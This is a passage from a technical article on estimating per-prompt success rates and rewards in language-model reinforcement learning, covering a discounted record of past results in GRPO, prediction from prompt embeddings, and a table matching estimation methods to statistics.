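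- a = λ · (old a) + passes
- b = λ · (old b) + fails

The estimated success probability is a/(a + b), and the estimated standard deviation is √(ab)/(a + b). If all eight of prompt B's completions fail on the first visit and λ = 0.5, then a is 0.5 and b is 8.5. The estimates are 0.056 and 0.23, near the true values of 0.05 and 0.22. Ordinary GRPO would estimate both as zero and make no update, but with these estimates each failed completion gets an advantage of −0.24.

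If the success probability stays constant over many visits, the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) of the plain average's. At λ = 0.5 that is a third, so eight completions per visit give the same variance as a plain average of 24. However, the record lags behind a changing model. If the success probability rises by 0.1 between successive visits, the estimate is eventually 0.1 too low at λ = 0.5 and 0.3 too low at λ = 0.75. With eight completions per visit and a success probability near 0.5, λ = 0.5 still gives a lower mean squared error than the plain average (0.020 against 0.031), but λ = 0.75 gives about three times the plain average's.

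Kim and colleagues measured the error by sampling 128 extra responses for a tenth of the prompts while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The error was lowest at λ = 0.4 and exceeded that of the plain average only at λ = 0.95 and 1.0. At λ = 0.4, the record was a better estimate than the plain average for groups of up to 16 completions.

Using the record in GRPO raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 26.55 to 29.98 for that model and from 48.99 to 51.31 for one with 8 billion parameters. On three tests outside mathematics, the gains were 10 and 8 points for the two models, respectively. The published significance tests seem to use repeated evaluations of one trained model per method, so they don't account for differences between training runs. The researchers also chose λ using scores that included the same mathematics benchmarks.

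The gains are surprisingly large given how little a better baseline can reduce the noise. A better estimate of the standard deviation gives hard prompts more weight, which may help. But adding the record to Dr. GRPO also gained 2 points, and Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the updates from unanimous groups.

### Predicting the average from the prompt

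An evaluator may not need any completions for a rough estimate. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five models and averaged their scores from a reward model. They used half the prompts to fit a linear formula that predicts this average from an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's content. For one of the reward models, the predictions on the other half explained 46% to 59% of the variance between prompts. They explained only 19% to 50% within single categories such as coding or mathematics, so part of their accuracy came from differences between categories.

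Suppose such a prediction explains half the variance between pass/fail prompts whose success probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. Its error variance is then B/2 = 1/24, the same as the average error variance of an estimate from four completions. The batch average has an error variance of B = 1/12, equivalent to two completions. Shrinking an estimate from eight completions towards the prediction therefore makes it as precise as one from 12 completions, compared with 10 when shrinking towards the batch average. With 100 completions, neither kind of shrinkage makes much difference.

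Predictions can fail badly on prompts unlike those used to fit the formula, and a new version of the model needs a new formula. Reward models are also trained only to compare answers to the same prompt. Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out that this training doesn't guarantee comparable scores across prompts, so the predictions might work less well with other reward models.

### Matching the method to the statistic

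| Method | Best suited to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Blackwellisation | Mean log-probability, KL divergence, word counts | The whole next-token distribution at each position |
| Sampling without repeats | Mean reward and entropy when a few answers hold most of the probability | Token probabilities and control of the sampler |
| Arithmetic sampling | Mean reward, pass@k, training groups | Token probabilities and control of the sampler |
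| Shrinkage | Mean reward of individual prompts with small n | Rewards for many similar prompts |
| Discounted record | Mean and standard deviation of pass/fail rewards during training | Earlier rewards for the same prompt |
| Prediction from the prompt | Rough mean reward with few or no completions | Rewards for many earlier prompts |

Commercial interfaces typically return log-probabilities for at most a few tokens and don't let users choose the sampler's random numbers, so the first three methods can't be used with them. The last three methods need only rewards.

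None of these methods reduces the number of completions needed to estimate the standard deviation in every case. Rao-Blackwellised values can't be used to estimate the standard deviation of log-probability, because they leave out the variation from drawing tokens. In the first two-token example, their standard deviation is 0.15, while the true one is 0.92.
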